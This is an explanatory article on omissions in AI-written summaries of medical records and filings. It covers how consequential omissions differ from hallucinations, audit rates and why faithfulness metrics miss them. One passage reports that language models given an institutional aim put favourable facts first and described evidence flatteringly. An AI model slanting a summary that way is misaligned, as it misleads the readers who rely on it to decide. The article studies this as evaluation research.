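# Which omissions in machine summaries change readers' decisions, and how to measure them

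## What is a consequential omission, and how does it differ from a hallucination?

A machine summary is a shortened version of a document or record, called the *source*, that a computer program writes for someone who may never read the whole. Most of these programs are now large language models (LLMs). Health systems use them to condense patient records, and financial firms use them to condense company filings, before a person or another program acts on the result. An *omission* is anything in the source that the summary does not convey, and it is a *consequential omission* if restoring it would change a given reader's decision. A *hallucination* is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. A summary with no hallucinations can still lead its reader to a different decision from the one the source supports.

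### Why every summary leaves things out

Karen Spärck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as "a reductive transformation of source text to summary text", made by selecting the important content or generalising over it. Selection drops facts, and generalisation loses detail by replacing several narrow statements with one broad one. Afantenos, Karkaletsis and Stamatopoulos, in *Summarization from medical documents*, quote a definition that limits a summary to half the length of its source. Current systems often cut much more. When Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had a language model condense sections of quarterly company filings into a fixed number of bullet points, the summaries were about 4% of the original length.

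A translation should normally keep everything in the source, so an evaluator can treat each missing piece as an error. The same rule doesn't work for summaries because unimportant content can make them less useful, as the language-generation researcher Ehud Reiter (2026) points out in *Dont ignore omissions!*. He asks whether the text contains the key content that its purpose requires, and judging that requires knowledge of the user.

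The effect of an omission depends heavily on the reader. In an invented example, a purchasing officer must approve or reject a supplier. The company's file contains ten facts about the supplier, but the officer receives a summary with four of them.

| Fact in the supplier's file | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| Has traded for twelve years | Yes |
| Quotes 8% below the next-lowest bid | Yes |
| Delivered 97% of last year's orders on time | Yes |
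| Holds a current quality certificate | Yes |
| Failed its latest safety audit | No |
| Carries the liability insurance that the buyer requires | No |
| Closes its only factory for two weeks each August | No |
| Allows thirty days for payment | No |
| Employs 140 people | No |
| Moved its head office in 2021 | No |

Suppose an officer deciding whether to approve a supplier reads a summary of its file that leaves out a failed audit and a head-office move. Every statement in the summary is true. The officer approves the supplier after reading the summary, but would reject it after seeing the failed audit in the full file. Leaving out the audit is a consequential omission. Leaving out the head-office move is not, because no officer would need it for this decision. An accounts clerk scheduling the first payment would judge the same summary differently, because the clerk needs the payment terms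 and not the audit.

Spärck Jones held that for this reason a general-purpose summary does not exist, and called the idea an *ignis fatuus*, a will-o'-the-wisp. What a summary should contain depends on who will read it, in what situation and for what purpose. A summary may help someone find a document, preview it or recall it after reading. Omissions are most dangerous when the summary replaces the document altogether, because an officer who relies on the summary alone will miss a fact that a reader who goes on to the source would find.

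### An error with no sentence to check

If the summary had stated that the supplier passed its safety audit, that would have been a hallucination. A careful officer could have caught it by looking up the audit in the file.

"Hallucination" also has a wider sense. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces a shift in the word's use from text not grounded in the input to text that is factually wrong about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts, from "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the material given to the model. A summary has a faithfulness hallucination if, for example, it says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article says the regulator approved it. The narrower, source-based sense is more practical for judging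 summaries because the evaluator has the source at hand. Under this sense, though, if the supplier's file overstates its on-time deliveries, a summary that repeats the figure counts as faithful even though the figure is wrong.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports the statements in the summary. *Coverage* is the share of the source's facts, or of its important facts, that the summary conveys. An evaluator measures faithfulness by checking the summary's statements against the source, and coverage by checking whether each fact in the source appears in the summary. The supplier summary is perfectly faithful but covers four facts out of ten.

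Omissions are harder to find than hallucinations because the check has to start from the source rather than the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omitted fact leaves no output to verify. Cahyono (2026) notes in *Remembered as Brief* that readers can compare a false statement with the source, but nothing on the page prompts them to do so when a fact is absent. Finding omissions means working through the source, deciding which facts belong in the summary and checking for each one. In the 5,000 hospital admissions that Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) studied in *OmitEHR*, the notes averaged 580 sentences per admission, while a summary of one admission might make a few dozen claims.

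Some evaluators exclude omissions on purpose. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for a working *LLM judge*, a language model that grades summaries or looks for errors in them. This judge compares clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Under its instructions, information that is in the transcript but missing from the note is not an error, and the judge must not flag it. This rule is sensible for measuring faithfulness, but a note that leaves out a drug allergy could still pass, so a pass doesn't mean the note is good.

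Researchers have also paid more attention to hallucination than to omission. Reiter searched the papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, another large conference in the field, the counts for that year were 64 and 1. These counts probably exaggerate the neglect, because a keyword search misses work that uses terms such as "completeness" or "coverage". Several papers from 2026 also take omission as their main subject. Reiter suspects that many researchers have preferred to study hallucinations, which they already know how to detect.

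Omissions and hallucinations are sometimes hard to tell apart. Suppose the file had recorded 97% on-time delivery for domestic orders only, and the summary gave the 97% without that restriction. One evaluator might call this an omission, while another might call it a hallucination because the source does not support the unrestricted claim. Dropping a whole fact, as with the audit, is clearly an omission.

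### Judging a summary by its text or by its use

Faithfulness and coverage both belong to *intrinsic evaluation*, which judges a summary by its text. An intrinsic evaluator may also check readability or compare the summary with a human-written one. *Extrinsic evaluation* judges a summary by how well people or programs do a task with it. In relevance assessment, an example given by Afantenos and colleagues, some judges read a document and others read its summary to decide whether the document concerns a given topic. The summary scores well if their answers agree.

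Spärck Jones considered how extrinsic evaluation would work in a more demanding case. She imagined a service that sends public librarians news of recent books, with summaries of reviews from literary weeklies, to help them decide what to buy. The librarians may not have the original reviews, so the summaries have to replace them. An evaluator could first check whether each summary includes the administrative information it should. A more searching test would be whether librarians can reach a decision from the summary at all, though they might fail because the review itself was vague. She thought evaluators could properly establish the quality of the summaries only by comparing decisions. Librarians who read the summaries should make the same purchases as they would from the full reviews.

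By this standard, the correct decision is the one that the source leads to. If a reviewer praised a bad book and librarians would buy it whether they read the review or the summary, the mistake is the reviewer's and the summary is adequate. If the safety inspectors were wrong and the supplier's factory is safe, approving the supplier might turn out well, but the summary still led to a decision that the full file would not have.

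Spärck Jones offered the librarians as an illustration and reported no experiment with them, but she did list the difficulties of running one. The evaluator needs independent decisions, which takes careful sampling, because a librarian who has just read the full review can hardly judge the summary afresh. Prices and other factors also influence purchases, so the study might have to be large. Two librarians can disagree even after reading the same full review, so an evaluator who attributes every difference to the summary will blame it for some ordinary disagreement between readers.

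In a later survey of the field, Spärck Jones (2007), in a second paper titled *Automatic summarising*, found the division between intrinsic and extrinsic too crude and replaced it with a scale. For the supplier summary, its four grades would look like this:

- *Semi-purpose*: someone inspects the summary for proper English.
- *Quasi-purpose*: someone compares it with a summary that an experienced buyer wrote.
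- *Pseudo-purpose*: officers approve or reject suppliers in a simulated task.
- *Full-purpose*: an evaluator follows real officers as they make real approvals.

Even the strongest task-based tests in her survey reached only the simulated grade. She also doubted that any evaluation is purely intrinsic. Whoever writes a model summary has some reader in mind, and if that reader is an accounts clerk, a close match to the model is very little evidence that a summary will serve the purchasing officer.

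### Missing, important and decisive

People who complain that a summary "left something out" may mean that a fact is missing, that an important fact is missing, or that the missing fact would have changed what they did. Usage in the field does not distinguish these meanings. Reiter applies the word "omission" only to important information, and Lin and colleagues only to clinically important information. Both definitions include a judgement of importance, which makes that judgement hard to examine. If "omission" means any missing fact, an evaluator can first establish what is absent and then argue about how much it matters.

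Deciding what a summary omits also takes judgement. If the supplier summary had mentioned "open compliance matters", it would have hinted at the failed audit without stating it. Lin and colleagues therefore use three grades for whether a summary leaves out the content of a source sentence, reflects it indirectly or states it directly. Two clinicians used these grades to compare 300 sentences from hospital notes with summaries that other clinicians had written. Their agreement was 0.647 on a weighted kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but the two still disagreed on many sentences about whether the summary contained the content at all.

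Importance is even less settled. The usual technical term is *salience*, meaning how much a fact deserves a place in the summary by some stated standard, but the standards vary. Lin and colleagues use the probability that a clinician would include the content. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, call a fact material if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. Without a stated standard, people disagree. Spärck Jones cites a 1961 experiment by Rath and colleagues in which people chose different source sentences for an extract. She attributes the disagreement to the instruction to mark important content, which she considers unavoidably vague.

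A fact can be important without changing the decision. Most buyers would want to know that the supplier carries the required insurance, but adding that fact to the summary only gives the officer one more reason to approve. Few buyers would rank the August closure as highly important, yet an officer who needs a delivery in mid-August might reject the supplier over it.

The definition of a consequential omission can be written compactly. Let *D*(*t*) be the decision that a given reader makes from a text *t*, let *S* be the summary, and let *f* be a fact that the summary omits. The omission of *f* is consequential when

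*D*(*S* + *f*) ≠ *D*(*S*).

Whether an omission is consequential depends on the reader, because *D* differs from one reader to the next. An officer who always calls the safety inspectors before approving anyone would learn of the failed audit anyway, so the omission would not change that officer's decision.

Lee and colleagues used a closely related comparison in their study of financial documents. Language models acted as readers and judged a company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full source and once from the summary. A *decision flip* occurs when the two judgements differ. They also had the models reread the full source, because some judgements change even without a summary. The rate of those changes is the *noise floor*. Only flips above that rate count against the summary, which addresses the problem of the disagreeing librarians.

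A flip shows that something in the summary changed the decision, but the cause may not be an omission. Giannouris and colleagues gave language models six true facts in each of 160 scenarios, first with neutral instructions and then with an institutional aim such as raising enrolment. The aim seldom made the models drop facts. More often, they moved the favourable facts earlier and described the evidence in more flattering terms. Such a text could mislead a reader even if it included every important fact, so an evaluator who wants to attribute a flip to an omission has to restore the missing fact and check whether the decision changes.

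Cahyono's results show why a list of important facts cannot replace that test. His benchmark covers an AI assistant's answers to everyday questions rather than summaries, but the same problem applies to both. Each question has a list of critical items, meaning information that changes the decision or protects the user. A language model played the user and stated a plan based on each answer. In every condition, 20 to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed, even though the answers in some conditions lacked critical items far more often than in others. Cahyono attributes this to capable readers filling the gaps from their own knowledge. The lists may also overrate some items, since language models wrote and checked them and the only human reviewer was not an expert. The test also had no human readers. Still, his explanation is plausible for a question about where to run a generator, because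 the danger of carbon monoxide is common knowledge. The purchasing officer, however, cannot know from general knowledge that this supplier failed its audit.

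## How often do machine summaries leave things out, and what kinds of facts go missing?

Most audits of machine-written medical summaries have found more omissions than hallucinations. Published omission rates range from about 3% to almost 50%, largely because auditors counted different things. Nearly all the careful counting comes from medicine, and much of it covers 2023 models, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current models.

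### What the audits found

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, sampled 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, condensed the clinician's note on each visit from a typical 800 words to about 235. Pairs of resident physicians then compared each summary with its note, section by section. They found that 47% of the summaries left out relevant information, 42% contained a hallucination, and a third had no errors.

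The 42% hallucination rate is less alarming than it looks. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations, GPT-4 had guessed at identifying details that the hospital had removed from the notes. Another 24 concerned follow-up appointments or advice that the note did not mention, and the advice was often appropriate. The residents also checked summaries of the same notes by an older model, GPT-3.5. Far fewer of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations (42% against 64%) and plain inaccuracies (10% against 36%), but almost as many contained omissions (47% against 50%). GPT-4's summaries were about a third shorter, which may have cancelled out some improvement in omissions.

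Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors by sentence instead of by summary. GPT-4 wrote 25 notes under each of 18 set-ups from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, and two doctors reviewed each note. The doctors marked a note sentence as a hallucination if the transcript gave no evidence for it, and a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. They marked 1.47% of the 12,999 note sentences as hallucinations and 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences as omissions.

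Researchers often quote a much more lopsided result, 46 omissions to 5 hallucinations, from Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. These numbers count comments from ten physicians in San Diego, who tried a summary tool built into their hospital's record system and wrote free-text feedback on 147 of its summaries. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by topic. One physician, for example, pointed out that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. Nobody checked all 147 summaries against the charts, so the 46 comments don't give an omission rate. The tool used the original GPT-4 and could handle only a few thousand words at a time, so some of the missing facts may have been in notes that the model never received.

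Feedback from doctors using a newer tool with their own patients is consistent with these results. Stanford University (2026) describes a program that drafted summaries of hospital stays, which physicians could ignore. According to TechTarget, physicians used its text in 57% of discharges over ten weeks. In feedback on 100 summaries, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

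The most recent large audit covers AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient; some were recordings with actors and others were scripted. A language model searched each note twelve times for possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one using the full note and transcript, and a third model settled disagreements.

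Of those suggestions, 618 were verified, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. A scribe connected to the patient's record might not have had to guess many of those details. Both percentages include errors other than omissions. Only 15.4% of the notes had a verified omission, and omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings, fewer than wrong statements (207) or additions (181). This audit is therefore the exception to the usual pattern, and much of the difference comes from how it verified errors.

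Doctors also leave things out of discharge summaries. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), physicians compared model-written and doctor-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' 1.82. Omissions explained most of the gap, at 1.75 per summary for the model and 0.86 for the doctors, while hallucinations were about equally common. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital reviewed 292 pairs of summaries and rated the model's less complete than the doctors' but about as correct.

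The doctors' versions are an imperfect standard for comparison, however. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies.

### Why the rates differ so widely

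| Audit | Who looked for errors | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Residents comparing 100 summaries with the notes | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| Asgari and colleagues | Doctors checking 450 notes sentence by sentence | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Kahl and colleagues | Ten physicians commenting freely on 147 summaries | 46 comments | 5 comments |
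| Stanford's tool, in TechTarget | Hospital physicians giving feedback on 100 summaries | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries |
| Fox and colleagues | Language models checking 565 notes against transcripts | 15.4% of notes; 23.1% of findings | 29.3% of findings (additions) |

Much of the spread in reported omission rates comes from studies using different units. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites rates from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in whole encounters. Asgari's percentage was less than a tenth of Williams's, but Asgari's audit found about six times as many omissions per document. Asgari's doctors marked 1,712 omitted sentences in 450 notes, or 3.8 per note, whereas Williams's residents listed 64 omissions in 100 summaries, or 0.64 per summary. This comparison is rough, because Asgari's doctors counted sentences, and one fact can take several sentences of conversation to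 establish.

Auditors also report omissions as a share of all errors, and that number can mislead in another way. If a scribe makes eight omissions and two hallucinations in a batch of notes, and its developer then removes one hallucination, the omission share rises from 80% to 89% even though the notes are no less complete. In the human audits that Fox and colleagues collected, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. Some of that range reflects real differences between products, since one team of reviewers found 83% for one scribe and 54% for another.

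How strictly errors are judged matters at least as much as the unit. Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 of their candidate errors, from 115 notes, twice, with the same notes and transcripts but different instructions. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates when it was told to reject any it could defensibly reject. It upheld 79.0% when it was told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% under the strict instruction to 96.5% under the lenient one.

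Strict review rejects suspected omissions more often than suspected fabrications, because a sceptical reviewer can nearly always argue that the note didn't need the missing fact. The panel upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. It also rejected a suspected omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which accounted for 10 of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined. A doctor who looks under "Allergies" might still miss an allergy that is recorded only in the patient's history.

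The true omission rate in these notes is therefore probably above 15.4%, at least by the standards of practising clinicians. Two clinicians looked at 13 errors of various kinds that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. This is weak evidence, because they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw and may tend to agree with anything flagged. Fox and colleagues cite a similar figure from ordinary practice, where physicians reviewing 356 of their own scribe-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18% of them.

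The number of errors found also depends on how reviewers checked the summaries. Williams's residents compared each summary with the source, using a list of sections to check. The physicians in San Diego and at Stanford could consult the records, but they were giving feedback on a tool, not auditing it. Reviewers working that way will notice a missing fact mainly if they already know it, so the physicians' reports probably undercount omissions and may undercount hallucinations as well.

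Summaries tend to omit more when the source is longer and has to be cut further. Bedi and colleagues had one model summarise five kinds of document and a stronger model, GPT-5, label each important source sentence missing from the summary as an omission. For short radiology findings, which the summarising model cut by about a third, 9.3% of source sentences were omissions. For the records behind hospital discharge summaries, which it cut to a tenth of their length, 61.0% were. Biomedical articles were an exception to the trend, as they were compressed the most but had an omission rate of 43.5%. Hallucination rates stayed between 4.4% and 8.5% across the five kinds of document.

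The 61.0% is hard to take at face value. Those hospital records averaged 358 sentences, so by GPT-5's standard, summaries of about 36 sentences should also have included the content of roughly 220 more. In the 5,000 admissions that Lin and colleagues studied, a model compared the records with the clinicians' own accounts of the hospital stay and found that 63.5% of the source sentences left no trace in those accounts. Most of the accounts would probably also fail a standard as demanding as GPT-5's.

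The same model can omit a lot or a little depending on its instructions. In one series of set-ups, Asgari and colleagues revised a prompt to include rules such as recording every important negative finding and always stating whether the patient has drug allergies. Omissions that the doctors considered major fell from 61 to none across 25 notes. In another set-up, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This produced 47 major omissions, roughly double the 24 with an ordinary structured prompt. The overall rate of 3.45% averages good and bad set-ups together, and the best results may be partly due to repeated tuning on the same small set of consultations.

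### Are omissions or hallucinations more serious?

The doctors in Asgari's study called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. By that standard, 44% of the hallucinations were major, against 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which is true per error. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

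Williams and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with the average omission rated as potentially more harmful than the average hallucination. An experienced emergency physician scored every error by GPT-4 from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. The worst error, however, was a hallucination. GPT-4 filled a gap in one note by attributing the patient's vertigo to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. The physician rated two omissions as potentially causing permanent harm. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

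Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, studied the notes that emergency doctors pass to the ward when they admit a patient. Three physicians each rated 50 notes written by a small language model, assuming that nobody would correct the notes. In 13 of the 150 ratings, they put the risk from missing information at the second-worst of five levels. They never rated that risk so high for doctors' notes, and they never rated the hallucinations as more than a mild risk.

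The rankings conflict partly because the averages depend on what reviewers count in each category. Asgari's doctors recorded 1,426 minor omissions, which lowered the average severity of omissions. If they had ignored trivial ones, they would have reported fewer omissions and a larger share of major ones. Similarly, the harmless follow-up advice in Williams's audit made hallucinations look less severe. Counting only serious errors avoids some of this problem, and among those, omissions outnumber hallucinations in all these studies. Omissions also made up five of the model's six most dangerous errors, and all five of the doctors', in the comparison of hospital discharge summaries. The counts of serious errors are very small in every study except Asgari's.

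All these grades are opinions about consequences, because no reviewer watched a doctor treat a patient using the summary. Asgari's definition of a major omission is close to that of a consequential omission, but the doctors who applied it had to imagine what a colleague might do. They also knew exactly what was missing, and they couldn't know whether the colleague would have asked the patient or found the fact elsewhere in the record.

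Reviewers disagree about severity as well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that when two language models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.18. Agreement was 0.66 when a different pair of models applied a written rubric to a larger set. People may do no better without a rubric. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a similar scale. A rubric can make graders consistent, but they could still be wrong about what a reader would do.

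### Which facts go missing

In the emergency department summaries, GPT-4 most often left out abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur. Scan results were the next most common omission, followed by symptoms and details of treatment in the department, especially consultations with specialists. Some of the missing facts look clearly important, including a suspected paracetamol overdose and a known blood clot in the lung. Others are debatable, such as a positive cocaine test that one resident listed as an omission but called "not extremely relevant".

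Omissions and hallucinations tended to occur in different places. In both Williams's audit and Asgari's, hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient's care. Of the major omissions in Asgari's notes, 55% concerned the patient's current problems, 35% concerned their medical, family and social history, and 10% concerned the plan or the information given to the patient. A doctor who checks only the plan would therefore miss most of the omissions that the reviewers considered serious.

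In Fox's audit of the scribes, the largest group of verified errors, about 47 distinct ones, concerned allergies and medication, though this group includes wrong and invented entries as well as missing ones. About 32 more were diagnoses that the doctor had stated aloud but the note left out. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without any diagnosis. The missing diagnoses all came from a single product and occurred in both of its note formats, so the cause is probably the design of the notes. A vendor could fix such a fault fairly easily once someone had found it.

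A summary may keep a finding but leave out the conditions that limit it. In an early study, *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, some summaries did not say which patients a trial had covered or what it had compared the treatment with. Reviewers identified such omissions as one cause of potential harm.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries made the conclusions broader. A summary might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general, change "reduced" to "reduces", or turn a finding into a recommendation. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer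 models tended to do worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model-written summaries with human ones and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models. The human summaries came from a digest that medical experts write for physicians. Press officers or journalists might have generalised more, which would have made the ratio smaller. The study also counts a change from past to present tense as a generalisation. Many readers would see little difference between "the drug reduced pain" and "the drug reduces pain", but losing the words "in adults under 50" could change whether a doctor prescribes it. The study found that models often drop limits on scope, but it did not measure how often the lost limits would have mattered to readers.

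A summary of many people's opinions can leave out the minority view. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, found that earlier summarisation models exaggerated the majority view in product reviews and political opinions and neglected the minority view. If 80 of 100 reviewers praise a pushchair and 20 report that its brakes failed, a summary that conveys only the praise is faithful to most of the reviews but omits the brake failures, which a parent would want to know about.

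Several of these patterns may come from differences in judgement about what belongs in a summary. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise the same documents at several lengths, then checked which questions about the document could still be answered from each summary. If a question could be answered from even the shortest summaries, the model had evidently given that information high priority.

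The models' priorities were fairly consistent, even across model families, but correlated only weakly with people's ratings of importance. The models also could not report their priorities accurately when asked. A second model may therefore be a poor safeguard against the first one's omissions, because it is likely to overlook the same things.

A summary can also leave out more about some people than about others. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with the gender swapped, so any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the model. Google's Gemma mentioned physical and mental health problems more often for men and played down women's needs. In one case, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility,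 but described the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences, so not all models have this problem.

Care services allocate help according to need, so an omission of this kind could plausibly lead to someone losing support. Rickman compared the wording of the summaries and did not test whether social workers would have decided differently. There is much less evidence from medical summaries in use. One of the physicians in San Diego noticed that a summary had left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient's medication had changed, and wondered whether the model was biased against considering women's symptoms. A single comment can't settle that, but swapping the gender in the records and summarising them again would test it directly.

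## Why do standard faithfulness scores miss omissions that matter?

Most automatic faithfulness scores check only the statements a summary makes, so a missing fact cannot lower them. Coverage scores do fall when facts are missing, but the common ones either count all facts equally or give more weight to facts that several people included in their own summaries. Neither approach weights facts by their relevance to the decision a reader is about to make.

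### Matching words with a reference summary

The earliest of these scores do not use the source at all. They compare the machine's summary with a *reference summary*, usually one that a person wrote of the same document. ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the word sequences that the two summaries share. For sequences of *n* words,

ROUGE-*n* = (sequences in the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all sequences in the reference).

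Suppose the reference summary reads "The supplier failed its latest safety audit" and the machine summary reads "The supplier passed its latest safety audit". The machine summary reverses the fact but still gets high ROUGE scores. Six of the seven words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.86, and four of the six word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.67.

ROUGE measures the share of the reference's wording that appears in the summary, so it does fall when the summary omits something the reference contains. But the size of the fall depends only on the number of words omitted. If 7 of the reference's 70 words concern the audit, omitting them lowers ROUGE-1 by at most 0.1, the same as omitting 7 words about the head office. If the reference doesn't mention the audit, omitting it from the summary does not lower the score.

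Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, had annotators mark the errors in ten systems' summaries of 150 news articles. Two systems had ROUGE-1 scores of 41.1 and 41.2 out of 100, but the annotators counted 193 missing key points in the first system's summaries and 287 in the second's.

Exact matching also penalises paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of "people like foreign cars", which shares more words with "people like visiting places abroad" than with "consumers prefer imported cars". Their score compares *embeddings* instead, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. For a reference *x* and a summary *y*, BERTScore's recall is

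*R* = (1/|*x*|) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*).

The program finds the closest match in the summary for each word of the reference, then averages the similarities. Precision is the same calculation starting from the summary's words, and the score usually reported combines the two. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence. This would probably give "audit" more weight, but it would also give more weight to the name of the town that the supplier's head office moved to.

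Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions, not summaries. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) later compared several scores with human judgements of completeness in a public collection of 2,500 news summaries. For individual summaries, the correlation with those judgements was 0.48 for ROUGE-1 and 0.46 for BERTScore, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation may be even weaker in medicine, because neither score correlated much with MED-OMIT, which grades missing medical facts by their effect on a diagnosis.

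### Checking each statement against the source

*Entailment checkers* compare the summary with the source itself, using a model that estimates how likely one text is to imply another. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found that such models work poorly when they compare a whole document with a whole summary, and much better when they compare one sentence with another. In one of their examples, a document of four sentences has a summary of three, and the model estimates the following probabilities:

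| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Strongest support** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest number in each of the three columns, which gives 0.67. Deleting the third summary sentence, which has no support, would raise the score to 0.985, as it should for a detector of unsupported claims.

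The first and last sentences of the document support nothing in the summary, and deleting both would lower the score only from 0.67 to 0.66. Even if they reported the document's most important facts, the summary would lose no points for omitting them.

A second version of SummaC learns from examples how to combine all the numbers in a column. AlignScore (2023) and MiniCheck (2024) also check whether the source supports a claim, but they use newer models.

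Question-answering checkers such as QAGS (2020) and QAFactEval (2022) generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and compare those answers with the summary. For the supplier summary, one question might be what share of orders arrived on time. No question would be about the safety audit, because the audit is not in the summary.

QuestEval (2021) is a partial exception. Laban and colleagues explain that it generates one set of questions from the summary and another from the source. If the second set included a question about the audit, a summary that did not answer it would score lower. But the summary would also score lower for omitting the year of the head-office move, so the evaluator would still need a way to decide which questions matter.

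FActScore (2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, meaning short statements that a checker can test one at a time, and reports the share that outside evidence supports. Its developers applied it to biographies. An evaluator can do the same for a summary by using the source as the evidence:

faithfulness = (atomic facts in the summary that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the summary).

The remaining approach is to ask a language model to grade the summary. G-Eval (2023) prompts GPT-4 to rate qualities such as consistency with the source and relevance, which is supposed to cover whether the summary selects the important content. A grader with those instructions could deduct marks for the missing audit. But in Song and colleagues' comparison, G-Eval's correlation with human completeness scores was only 0.31 for individual summaries, lower than ROUGE-1's. The comparison was a little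 unfair because G-Eval had no completeness rating, so Song and colleagues used its nearest existing ratings. When they rewrote its prompts to fit the task, it still did worse than their own method.

G-Eval was much better at ranking the 25 systems that wrote the summaries, with a correlation of 0.91. Errors on individual summaries tend to cancel out in a system's average. A developer choosing between systems could therefore find the grades useful, but a purchasing officer with only one summary of one supplier has no average in which errors could cancel out.

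### Why any four true facts score 1.0

All four statements in the supplier summary are true, so its faithfulness is 4 ÷ 4, or 1.0. The ten facts in the file allow 210 different four-fact summaries, and 126 of them leave out the failed audit. All 210 score 1.0, as does a summary containing only the fact that the company employs 140 people.

In statistical terms, a support score measures *precision*, the share of a summary's statements that are correct, while coverage is called *recall*. A writer can keep precision high by saying little, since each extra statement could be wrong.

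In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) measured both quantities in explanations of Formula 1 race decisions. Six language models received timing data from races and explained decisions such as when a driver changed tyres. For each decision, a program listed the facts that a good explanation should include, such as the laps on which the driver stopped and the finishing position. The test sample contained 207 decisions, with prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

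In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 46% of the listed facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, 0.82, but covered 84% of the facts and ranked first by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Santillana emphasises that Grok ranked last by F1, but that matters less because the five models below Claude all scored between 0.61 and 0.65. The rankings changed less in English, where Claude and Grok took the top two places on both measures but swapped order.

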